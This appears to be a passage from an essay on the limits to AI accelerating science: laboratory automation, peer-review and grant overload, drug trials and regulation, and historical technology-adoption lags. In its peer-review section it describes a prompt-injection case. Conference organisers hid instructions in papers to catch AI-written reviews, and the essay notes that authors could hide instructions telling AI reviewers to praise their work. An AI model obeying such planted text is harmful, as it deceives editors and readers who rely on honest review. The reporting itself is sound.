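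Automation can improve experiments as well as speed them up. Musslick and colleagues describe research on newborn chicks in which automatic data collection removed the influence of the experimenters' expectations. Earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns did not hold up.

The most famous claim for a self-driving laboratory came in November 2023, when a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described its A-Lab in *Nature*. Software chose recipes for inorganic compounds, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program compared each product's X-ray pattern with the expected one. If a recipe failed, the software tried another. The team wrote that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

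Other chemists soon disputed this. In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Leeman and colleagues, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London, concluded that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They argued that the program had misread many of the X-ray patterns. It often looked for a compound with its metal atoms in a regular arrangement, when the powder was probably a known material with the same atoms mixed at random.

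The robots worked, but interpreting the measurement was the weak step. The software used that interpretation to decide when it had succeeded, so a wrong one could end the search early. Analysis programs have had almost three years to improve since then, so the episode is poor evidence about the best laboratories of 2026. It still shows why counting a self-driving laboratory's reported successes isn't enough.

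Musslick and colleagues mention one machine-learning effort that proposed more than 2.2 million new materials. Even an accurate A-Lab, working at its pace of 58 materials in 17 days, would take nearly 1,800 years to attempt them all, and a hundred A-Labs would take 18 years. Chemists will never need to make most of these materials, so they still depend heavily on models that rank the candidates well.

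### Ordering experiments remotely

A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers order over the internet. If one university uses a $5 million robot for 40 hours a week, the robot costs about $480 an hour over five years, excluding staff and repairs. If customers around the world kept it busy for 150 hours a week, the cost would drop to about $130 an hour. An AI system could order experiments without owning a laboratory or asking a technician.

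In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They asked the model to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, in which biologists make proteins with machinery taken from cells instead of with living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best one produced the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best previously published recipe.

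People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and helped to improve the procedures. The comparison with an earlier recipe also can't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices and how much from trying 36,000 mixtures. To find out, the companies would have to give a conventional search program, or a team of biologists, the same number of tests.

The task suited the laboratory unusually well because the reactions are quick, hundreds fit on one plastic plate, and an instrument can measure the result directly. Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures, many of them in parallel, so the laboratory had to wait for results only six times. Both companies reported results for one protein, so biologists would need to test whether the recipe also saves money on others.

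Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, as saying that few kinds of physical experiment can be automated, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Zou also says that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind, which has reason to be optimistic about these laboratories, agrees that they suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. It reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of facilities, which could spread the cost.

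### From sixty-four weeks to twelve

Drug companies have some of the best figures on how much faster this kind of work can get. Chemists design a molecule, make it, test it, and use the result to design the next one. Novo Nordisk told CNA in November 2026 that AI had cut the number of these cycles from around eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four. If the cycles run back to back, the work takes 12 weeks instead of about 64.

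| | Eight-week cycles | Four-week cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cycles | 64 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Three cycles | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |

Cutting the number of cycles from eight to three makes the work 8/3, or about 2.7, times as fast, and halving the length of each cycle makes it twice as fast. Together they make it about 5.3 times as fast. The number of weeks each change saves depends on which comes first. Cutting the number of cycles saves 40 weeks if each cycle still takes eight weeks, but only 20 if each already takes four.

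A company needs fewer cycles when it chooses better molecules, because its chemists can learn as much from three cycles as they used to learn from eight. This is one of the ways past the ceiling in Jones's model. But even a model that always chose the right molecule would leave one cycle, because somebody has to make the molecule and confirm that it works. With four-week cycles, that would cut the original 64 weeks to four, a sixteenfold gain. Any further gain has to come from faster chemistry and faster tests, which are limited by the time the reactions and the cells need.

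These are the company's own round numbers, and CNA's report doesn't say how many projects they cover or how Novo Nordisk separated the effect of AI from that of other changes. They also describe only part of drug development. If the 64 weeks were part of a three-year project and nothing else changed, the project would now take two years, making it 1.5 times as fast. Novartis, another large drug company, similarly reports that its average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate fell from three years to between 18 months and two years. Sanofi expects AI to shorten its early research by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five.

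Saving a year matters a lot to a patient waiting for the drug, but it is 7% to 10% of the 10 to 15 years it usually takes to bring a drug to market. Clinical trials and the work surrounding them account for most of that time. Bristol Myers Squibb's research chief told CNA that the company's "next area" was to connect its AI models to automated laboratories, so robots may speed up the industry's work more than they have so far.

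### Experiments that stay slow

Robots can handle cells day and night, but this doesn't make the cells divide any faster. Growing a thousand cells into a billion takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days for a type that divides once a day. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug makes mice live longer has to wait for the mice to die, which usually takes two to three years. A blood test that predicted lifespan could shorten the wait, but only after biologists had checked it against mice that lived out their lives.

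Rare events require many observations, however clever the observer is. If something happens on average once in 10,000 trials, a scientist who runs 30,000 still has a 5% chance of never seeing it. Robots help when trials are cheap and can run side by side, as with bacteria in tiny wells. They help much less when each trial is a person taking a medicine, or when astronomers are waiting for a star in our galaxy to explode. A simulation can produce rare events on demand only if its builders already understood what causes them.

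Better planning can do little to shorten the queue for some very large instruments. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time at experimental facilities, and expects more AI-generated ideas to make this worse. AI could help physicists choose which measurements to make and get more out of each one, but it would not quickly give them a second Large Hadron Collider. CERN's member states approved the existing one in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. A government could speed up such a project by spending more, but contractors would still have to dig the tunnel and make the magnets.

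Inventing new tools is a particular problem for Amodei's forecast, because the major discoveries it relies on are usually tools. Current self-driving laboratories are poorly suited to this. Musslick and colleagues point out that software for designing experiments searches among manipulations that people have already defined, while new lines of research often need new ones. A robot that moves liquid between plates can test a million mixtures, but if a discovery requires a new kind of microscope, somebody has to build it first. An AI system could design the microscope and tell technicians how to assemble it, as Amodei's virtual biologist would, but the speed of that work would depend on workshops, suppliers and skilled workers, at least until robots could do it too.

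## Limits set by peer review, funding and regulatory approval

Once an experiment is finished, referees judge whether the paper deserves attention, grant panels choose whom to fund next, and regulators decide whether doctors may prescribe a new drug. AI can increase the number of papers, proposals and candidate drugs much faster than institutions can find qualified people to judge them. The capacity objection is that decisions will therefore take longer or each will get less care.

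### One editor's queue

Suppose a journal editor can handle an average of 20 papers a month. About 16 arrive each month, at random times, and some need far more work than others. In a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(20 − 16) of a month, or about a week. It rises to two weeks at 18 papers a month and to a month at 19. The delay grows steeply even though the editor still has spare time on average, because less of that time is left to clear the backlog from busy spells.

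If AI raises submissions to 30 a month, the backlog grows by 10 papers every month. After a year, 120 papers are waiting, and a new one will wait six months. The editor can stop the backlog from growing by spending a third less time on each paper, rejecting 10 papers a month almost unread, finding someone to share the work, or limiting how many papers each author may submit.

Rejected papers add to reviewers' workload because authors submit them elsewhere. If each submission had a one-in-four chance of acceptance and authors kept trying, the average paper would go through four rounds of review before publication. Careless reviewing makes this worse, since authors who think the outcome is mostly luck have good reason to try again.

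### Conferences that can't postpone

Peer-review overload is best documented in machine learning. Researchers in the field publish mainly at annual conferences, and submissions to one of the largest, NeurIPS, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Submissions to the main computer-vision conference grew more slowly than AAAI's, by 24%, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

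A conference has a fixed date, so it can't let its backlog grow. It has to find more reviewers or review less carefully. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, so the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers. This didn't solve the problem, because capacity depends on more than the number of reviewers.

The harder part is finding reviewers who know enough. The organisers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, say that newcomers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design or know whether a finding is new. A field with many more newcomers than experts may have too few qualified reviewers. The organisers add that much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. AI has since made it easy for people to produce something that looks like a paper, even if they can't check its claims. About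 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review other papers in return.

ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions that year, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per reviewer. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for the 2027 conference. If it is right, giving each paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take about 234,000 reviews, or 13 from each 2026 reviewer.

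ICLR had already introduced limits for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers, and authors new to the field may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among the authors. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers the year before. The organisers find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many, but they set the limit high partly to protect junior researchers who don't control which papers their supervisor joins.

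### Reviews that nobody wrote

Overworked reviewers can also have AI write their reviews. The detection company Pangram analysed 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, classified 21% as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Such detectors make mistakes, but a similar test labelled nearly all of the 2022 reviews as human, so false positives can't explain most of the increase.

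In 2026 ICML, a third large conference, let reviewers state a preference between a ban on AI and a rule that allowed limited help. To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI model include telltale phrases in its review. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical account, says that the organisers flagged about 800 reviews by reviewers under the ban, checked each one by hand, and rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. This deterred cheating but required more human work, which the conference was short of.

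AI help did not noticeably shift the scores. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, describes a study of 24,661 submissions in which the average score differed by 0.002 points between the two rules. Many people may have ignored the ban, or limited help may make little difference to a reviewer's verdict. AI help could also have made decisions worse without changing the average, by raising the scores of weak papers and lowering those of good ones.

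Fake citations are more direct evidence that reviewers miss things. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it examined. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The 51 papers are only about 1% of those examined, and an invented reference does not make a paper's results false, but it does mean that nobody had looked it up. ICLR now uses software to search for such references, but the software raises many false alarms, so at least three people had to examine each paper it flagged.

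### Delay and rationing at arXiv

Scientists in physics, mathematics and computing post papers on the website arXiv before peer review. Volunteer moderators check only that a submission is suitable, but they too have fallen behind. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 requests for support that month. Monthly submissions had taken the previous eight years to double.

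Since arXiv has no deadline, overload causes delays. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a few authors who submit many poor papers hold up good ones by days or weeks, according to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026). arXiv is therefore limiting each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. The Insider (2026) explains that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, and that a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a team of five could still submit ten papers a month.

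arXiv calls the limit a stopgap. It had already stopped accepting survey articles in computer science unless a journal or conference had reviewed them first. It also suspends authors for a year if they post unchecked AI output, and CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references as an example of the evidence it requires. These measures protect moderators, but the two-paper limit treats a careful researcher with three good results in a month exactly like someone with three bad ones.

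The problem extends beyond machine learning. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared. Papers with more AI-written text were harder to read, and the journal rejected them more often. The extra submissions therefore increased referees' workload more than they increased the number of publishable papers.

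### Adding AI reviewers to the queue

If AI doubled the editor's capacity to 40 papers a month, the editor could keep up with 30 submissions a month, and the average delay would be 1/(40 − 30) of a month, or three days. Defenders of AI in science can argue that the technology that increases the number of papers will also help people handle them. Jimenez and colleagues say that human referees cannot keep up with plausible manuscripts written at machine speed, but they expect AI to expand the capacity for checking as well, provided institutions change the way they work.

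Whether this works depends on how accurate the AI reviewers are. Encouragingly, scientists in Kim and colleagues' comparison rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above those of the best human referee. Consistency is a weaker point. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews of ICLR papers, the most consistent model gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. Ten identical scores is a strict standard, though. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would meet it for only about 54% of papers, and people who reread a paper after forgetting it would probably change their minds more often. Even a perfectly consistent reviewer could be wrong, and several AI reviewers may share the same blind spot.

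AI tools for vetting papers can also be tricked, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. ICML's trap worked because AI models followed instructions hidden in a paper, so an author could trick an AI reviewer by hiding instructions to praise the work.

A safer use of AI is to improve papers before they are submitted. Google offers authors an AI tool that comments on drafts, and conference reviewers never see the comments. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results from ICML, where 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments. The authors who responded may have been the most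 satisfied, and several of the people reporting the results work for Google. Still, when an author fixes a gap in a proof before submitting it, referees don't have to find it.

ICLR's organisers distinguish whether a paper is correct from whether it matters. Correctness is mostly objective but can take enormous work to check, so AI could save reviewers a lot of time. The organisers consider importance entirely subjective and intend to leave that judgement to people. If they do, human attention will still limit how many results a field can take up, even if checking is perfect.

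Peer review is less of a limit on research itself. Machine-learning researchers read and build on one another's papers long before a conference accepts them, and an AI company can use its own discoveries without a referee's approval. An overloaded review system mainly harms people who rely on reviewers' judgments, such as university hiring committees and doctors who don't have time to check a paper's statistics.

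### More applications for the same money

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, faced the same problem with grant applications. Some principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The NIH feared that this would overload its review system. In July 2025 it announced that from 25 September it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, and that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written.

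The cap of six applications a year stops extreme cases but does not return the total to its old level, because relatively few investigators had been submitting more than six. If AI made applications so much easier to write that a typical investigator submitted six a year instead of two, the total would triple without anyone exceeding the cap.

Extra applications do even less good than extra papers when the budget is fixed. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications, each of which takes 100 hours to write, and funds 2,000 of them. AI halves the writing time, and researchers respond by submitting twice as many. They still spend a million hours in total, and the agency's reviewers have twice as much to read. The agency still funds 2,000 projects, so the success rate falls from 20% to 10%. Research benefits only if the extra applications contain better ideas and the reviewers can recognise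 them.

Funders can change how they select grants fairly easily. The Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy already sometimes draw lots among good applications that reviewers can't separate, which saves some of the effort of ranking them. A government that expected AI to multiply good proposals could also increase the budget. The capacity of grant panels therefore limits how fast public research could respond to AI, but this limit is hardly permanent.

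### From the first volunteer to approval

Drug regulation is the strictest of the three systems because a wrong decision can kill people. In preclinical work, a company chooses a molecule and tests it in cells and animals. Trials in people then usually have three phases. The lengths below are typical ranges from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The success rates are 2024 figures from Citeline, a company that tracks drug trials, as quoted in *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman.

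| Stage | Main question | Typical length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | Several months to two years | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group, and what are the less common side effects? | One to four years | 55% |

Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 47 go on to Phase II, about 13 reach Phase III and about seven (7.2%) complete it. Citeline puts the overall chance of approval at 6.7%, an all-time low, so about 93% of the drugs that complete Phase III win approval. Regulators turn down few drugs at the end, although the evidence they demand explains why companies run such large trials. Most drugs fail earlier, often because they don't work in patients as their developers expected.

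Drug companies say AI already helps before trials begin. In November 2026 CNA reported that some of the largest had cut by up to half the time needed to produce a new molecule and move it into the clinic. This has not yet brought many drugs to patients. In March researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most were still in early trials. If all 129 were starting Phase I and succeeded at the same rate as other drugs, about nine would win approval.

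Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, expects a sharp rise in AI-developed drugs over the next three years, but he expects bottlenecks in human trials and regulation to keep approval from getting any faster. Amodei, who is more hopeful, said on the day Anthropic's shares began trading that trials and experiments would still take time but that AI could substantially accelerate them.

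### Saving time and avoiding failure

Suppose a successful drug takes twelve years to develop, four of them preclinical. If AI halved the preclinical stage, development would take ten years, making it 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI eliminated the preclinical stage, the remaining eight years would limit development to 1.5 times its original speed.

A higher success rate would lead to more approved drugs, but none of them would arrive sooner. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that 45% of drugs from "AI-native" biotechnology companies advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. If all companies raised Phase II success from Citeline's 28% to 45% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 6.7 × 45/28, or about 10.8%. The same number of Phase I trials would then lead to about 60% more approved drugs.

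Better drug candidates would also mean more large trials. Out of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 21 would reach Phase III instead of 13. If the industry had only enough money, hospitals and willing patients to test 13, the other eight would have to wait and the number of approvals would not rise. Companies could instead start fewer Phase I trials and get the same seven drugs for less money, but getting more drugs would require paying for more Phase III trials.

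PYMNTS describes the data behind the 45% as limited. If the figure came from 20 drugs, for example, of which nine advanced, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. A drug can also advance without working, because a small company with only one promising drug may continue after results that would lead a large company to stop. A&O Shearman notes that companies crowd onto biological targets that others have already validated, and that AI can reinforce this habit because it works best where data exist. A company that chose such targets would have a higher success rate without having learned to predict what happens in patients. The firm reports that success rates across the industry have not improved, but too few AI-enabled drugs have finished their trials to have moved the average much.

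### Rules that governments can change

Part of the eight years after the preclinical stage is spent waiting for people to process applications. The FDA normally takes ten to twelve months to review a finished application. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise a review in one to two months for drugs that serve national priorities. That would save roughly nine months, or about 6% of the twelve-year path. The time saved matters to a sick patient, but halving preclinical work would save more.

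Regulators and companies could save more time by changing the trials. A company usually has to finish one phase, analyse it, plan the next and recruit new patients. A&O Shearman expects AI to support designs that combine the phases, and says AI already shortens the preparation of trials and regulatory documents. Some companies may hesitate until they know what regulators will accept. The FDA and its European counterpart have published ten guiding principles for using AI in drug development, according to PYMNTS, and the FDA has received more than 1,500 submissions involving AI.

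More effective drugs can be tested in much smaller trials. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a lot of the slowness of trials comes from having to test drugs that barely work. The statistics support this. Suppose a disease kills 40% of patients within a year. Researchers need about 1,470 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drug that lowers this to 35%. They need only about 80 per group if the drug lowers it to 20%. Finding 160 patients takes far less time than finding nearly 3,000. But measuring deaths within a year still takes a year, unless the benefit is so large that researchers can stop the trial early.

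Researchers can avoid some of that wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a blood test shows within weeks whether an HIV drug is suppressing the virus, so regulators don't have to wait to see who develops AIDS. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

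Relying on a bad surrogate can kill patients. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial of two of them, encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Better AI might find surrogates that people have missed, and it could test them on records and stored blood from old trials without waiting for new patients. But a surrogate that predicted the effects of older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way.

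### The COVID-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest evidence that approval can be quick. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain authorised another vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken many years to develop.

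Governments and companies removed most of the delays over money and paperwork. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, regulators reviewed the data as they came in, and governments bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that factories could start early. These changes did not require cleverer scientists, and they support the view that governments can cut years from the usual schedule if they care enough.

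Designing Moderna's vaccine took days, however, while testing the vaccines in people took most of the year. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, planned for tens of thousands of volunteers, began in late July. By mid-November, 170 volunteers had caught COVID-19. Of those, 162 had received a placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The trial produced a result quickly because the virus was spreading fast. If infections had been a tenth as common, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long to see the same number of cases. Scientists also started with years of research on related coronaviruses and on the technology behind the vaccines.

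Nobody could know in December 2020 how well the vaccines would protect people after a year. Heart inflammation, a rare side effect seen mostly in young men, became known only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. A trial in which about 22,000 people got the vaccine was too small to reveal it reliably.

### Effects that take years to appear

The vaccines show why it matters which part of the delay comes from rules. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop. Four go to preclinical work, three to planning, recruitment, gaps between phases and official review, and five to treating and observing patients. If AI halves the preclinical stage and reform removes all three years of waiting, development takes seven years and is 1.7 times as fast. If the preclinical stage disappears as well, the five years of treatment and observation remain, and development is 2.4 times as fast.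 Any further speedup requires learning the same thing from a shorter period of observation.

How much a clinical trial can be shortened depends on the disease. Researchers may be able to tell within days whether an antibiotic works against a severe infection. A drug meant to prevent dementia might have to be tested in healthy people in their sixties who would not have become ill until their late seventies. Regulators could accept a brain scan as a surrogate, but researchers must first show that changing what the scan measures prevents dementia.

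Governments could also approve drugs with less evidence and monitor patients afterwards. Patients would get both good and bad drugs sooner, but the harm might take just as long to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in daughters exposed before birth, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. A 1953 trial that followed pregnant women until they gave birth showed that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but such a trial could not have revealed the cancer. To catch it sooner, scientists would have had to predict it from animal experiments or the drug's chemistry.

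## Delays between discovery and widespread use

Doctors can prescribe a treatment once a regulator approves it, but they don't have to. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice to the whole fleet until 1795.

According to the adoption-lag objection, that 48-year wait is fairly typical. A discovery changes how people live only once it is widely used, which has usually taken decades. Much of that time is spent on building, retraining and persuading, which better research does little to speed up. AI could therefore automate science and leave daily life much the same for a generation, even if all its discoveries were true and useful.

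Researchers have measured the delays from a scientific paper to an invention, from a laboratory finding to a medical treatment, and from an invention to its use around the world.

### From paper to patent, and from laboratory to clinic

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied the first delay by tracing citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. According to *Beyond Patents* in Issues in Science and Technology, 61% of the patents linked back to a research article, and 80% of the articles with at least one citation linked forward to a patent. Many of these links were indirect, as when a patent cites an older patent that cites a paper.

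Most science that other scientists use eventually connects to an invention, but it takes a while. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, a scientific article waits ten years on average for its first citation in a patent. The true wait is longer because that average leaves out every article that no patent has cited yet, such as a 2015 paper that will get its first patent citation in 2045. In clean energy, the average lag between a finding and its appearance in a patent has grown from about five years to about eight since the 1980s.

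In 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and colleagues measured the second delay in medicine by working backwards from 32 successful treatments, each with very highly cited clinical studies. The median time from the first description of a treatment to the first of those studies was 24 years. In a 2003 paper, some of the same researchers had worked forwards from 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, in which scientists claimed that a finding had promise for medicine. By 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial, five to a licensed treatment, and one to a treatment in wide use.

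In the forward study, most promising discoveries hadn't reached patients after roughly 20 years, and many never will. A forecaster who saw only the backward study might expect a promising discovery to reach patients in about 24 years. Researchers also measure lags between different events. In 2011, Zoë Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of medical lags and noticed that three of them agreed on 17 years while measuring different parts of the process.

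### Forty-five years

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the most widely used figures for the third delay. It covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries, and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the curve of its use, rather than by looking up the first user. Use typically grows fast at first and then more slowly, so the bend in the curve indicates roughly when adoption began. Their working paper (2008) had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but only 836 gave plausible and precise dates. The average lag in that version was 47 years and the median 35, because a few very long lags pull up the average. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent, they estimate adoption in 1813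 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. A forecaster who cares about the richest countries should therefore expect a lag much shorter than 45 years.

The 45-year figure covers only the time until a technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) separates arrival from how intensively people then use the technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applied the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag before arrival was 41 years, and developing countries, once they had a technology, used it about 53% as intensively as rich ones.

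| Technology | Start of the clock | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Both studies cover technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose ones that rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so inventions that never caught on can't lengthen the average. The newest technologies also look especially fast because the data end in 2023, 14 years after 4G appeared, so the data can't include a 4G lag longer than 14 years. The starting dates also differ in kind. The lag for 4G starts with a commercial launch in Norway, while the lag for solar power starts with a silicon cell at Bell Labs. The 4G lag would be longer than two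 years if it started with the first laboratory work on the underlying technology.

### Electric motors in old factories

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave the best-known explanation of why adoption can take so long. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took about two more decades to reach half.

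In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners stacked several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short and placed machines where the shafts could reach them, even if materials then had to travel back and forth. If a shaft stopped, so did every machine it drove.

The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this arrangement. Under a system called group drive, each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. That saved some energy but left the building and the order of work unchanged. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that engineers could then put the whole factory on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. The buildings could be lighter,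 since the walls no longer had to hold up the shafts, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

An owner needed a new factory to get these gains, and the old one usually still worked. Suppose a new plant cost $1 million and would save $50,000 a year. Borrowing the money at 6% interest would cost $60,000 a year, so a sensible owner would wait. When the old plant wore out, the owner had to pay for a new building anyway and had good reason to choose the electric design. Better motors could have led some owners to replace their plants sooner, but many owners understood the new technology and were right to wait.

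Electricity also had to get cheaper. Its price fell substantially after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced generators in individual factories. This shift required political as well as engineering changes. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Over the same decade, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was common to most factories.

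Electricity wasn't the only possible cause of the rise in productivity, and David and Wright call a purely technological explanation inadequate. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to train and keep workers. Investment in new plants was also high. The history shows that productivity gains can take forty years to arrive, after factories are rebuilt, but it doesn't show how much of the delay the old buildings caused.

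### Computers in the productivity statistics

David told this story to explain why heavy spending on computers had hardly raised measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David suggested that computers in 1990 were like motors in 1900, with their main effects still to come. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, although it slowed again about a decade later.

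In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman applies this productivity paradox to AI in science. He cites a survey of executives in which about 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity over three years. He writes that the gains from computers came only after organisations had restructured their work and retrained their staff. He expects science to follow the same course or a worse one, because universities, funders and journals set much of its pace. For instance, a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and material-transfer agreements between universities can take many months. He would rather have funders decide on proposals within four weeks than have AI analyse a dataset ten times faster.

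His best example also suggests how the wait could be short. A San Francisco startup called Capable announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system was AI for designing drugs. The company had built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. But Capable didn't have to wait for an old laboratory to wear out, because it had never had one. If new organisations can do this, automated science might spread through startups while universities change slowly, much as electric power gained most in new buildings. (The 24 hours are the company's claim and cover early tests, not the years of trials that follow.)

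### Arguments that AI will spread slowly

Two essays make general forecasts from these histories. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang note that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. They think only strong evidence should persuade anyone that AI will break the pattern.

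They then describe obstacles that AI would have to overcome together. Robots lag behind language models, and much expert knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even good technology can go unused. Train drivers on the London Underground, for example, earn close to twice the national median, although machines that could wholly or partly replace them have existed for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s. Regulation and physical complexity slow housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up more than a third of the American economy.

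The technical part of this argument has become outdated faster than the social part. Ramani and Wang cite a review of predictions about self-driving cars, which found that all 27 predictions that had come due were wrong, but driverless taxis have since gone into service in several American cities. The predictions were too early, as one would expect if the technology was delayed rather than impossible. However, London Underground trains still have drivers because of politics and rules.

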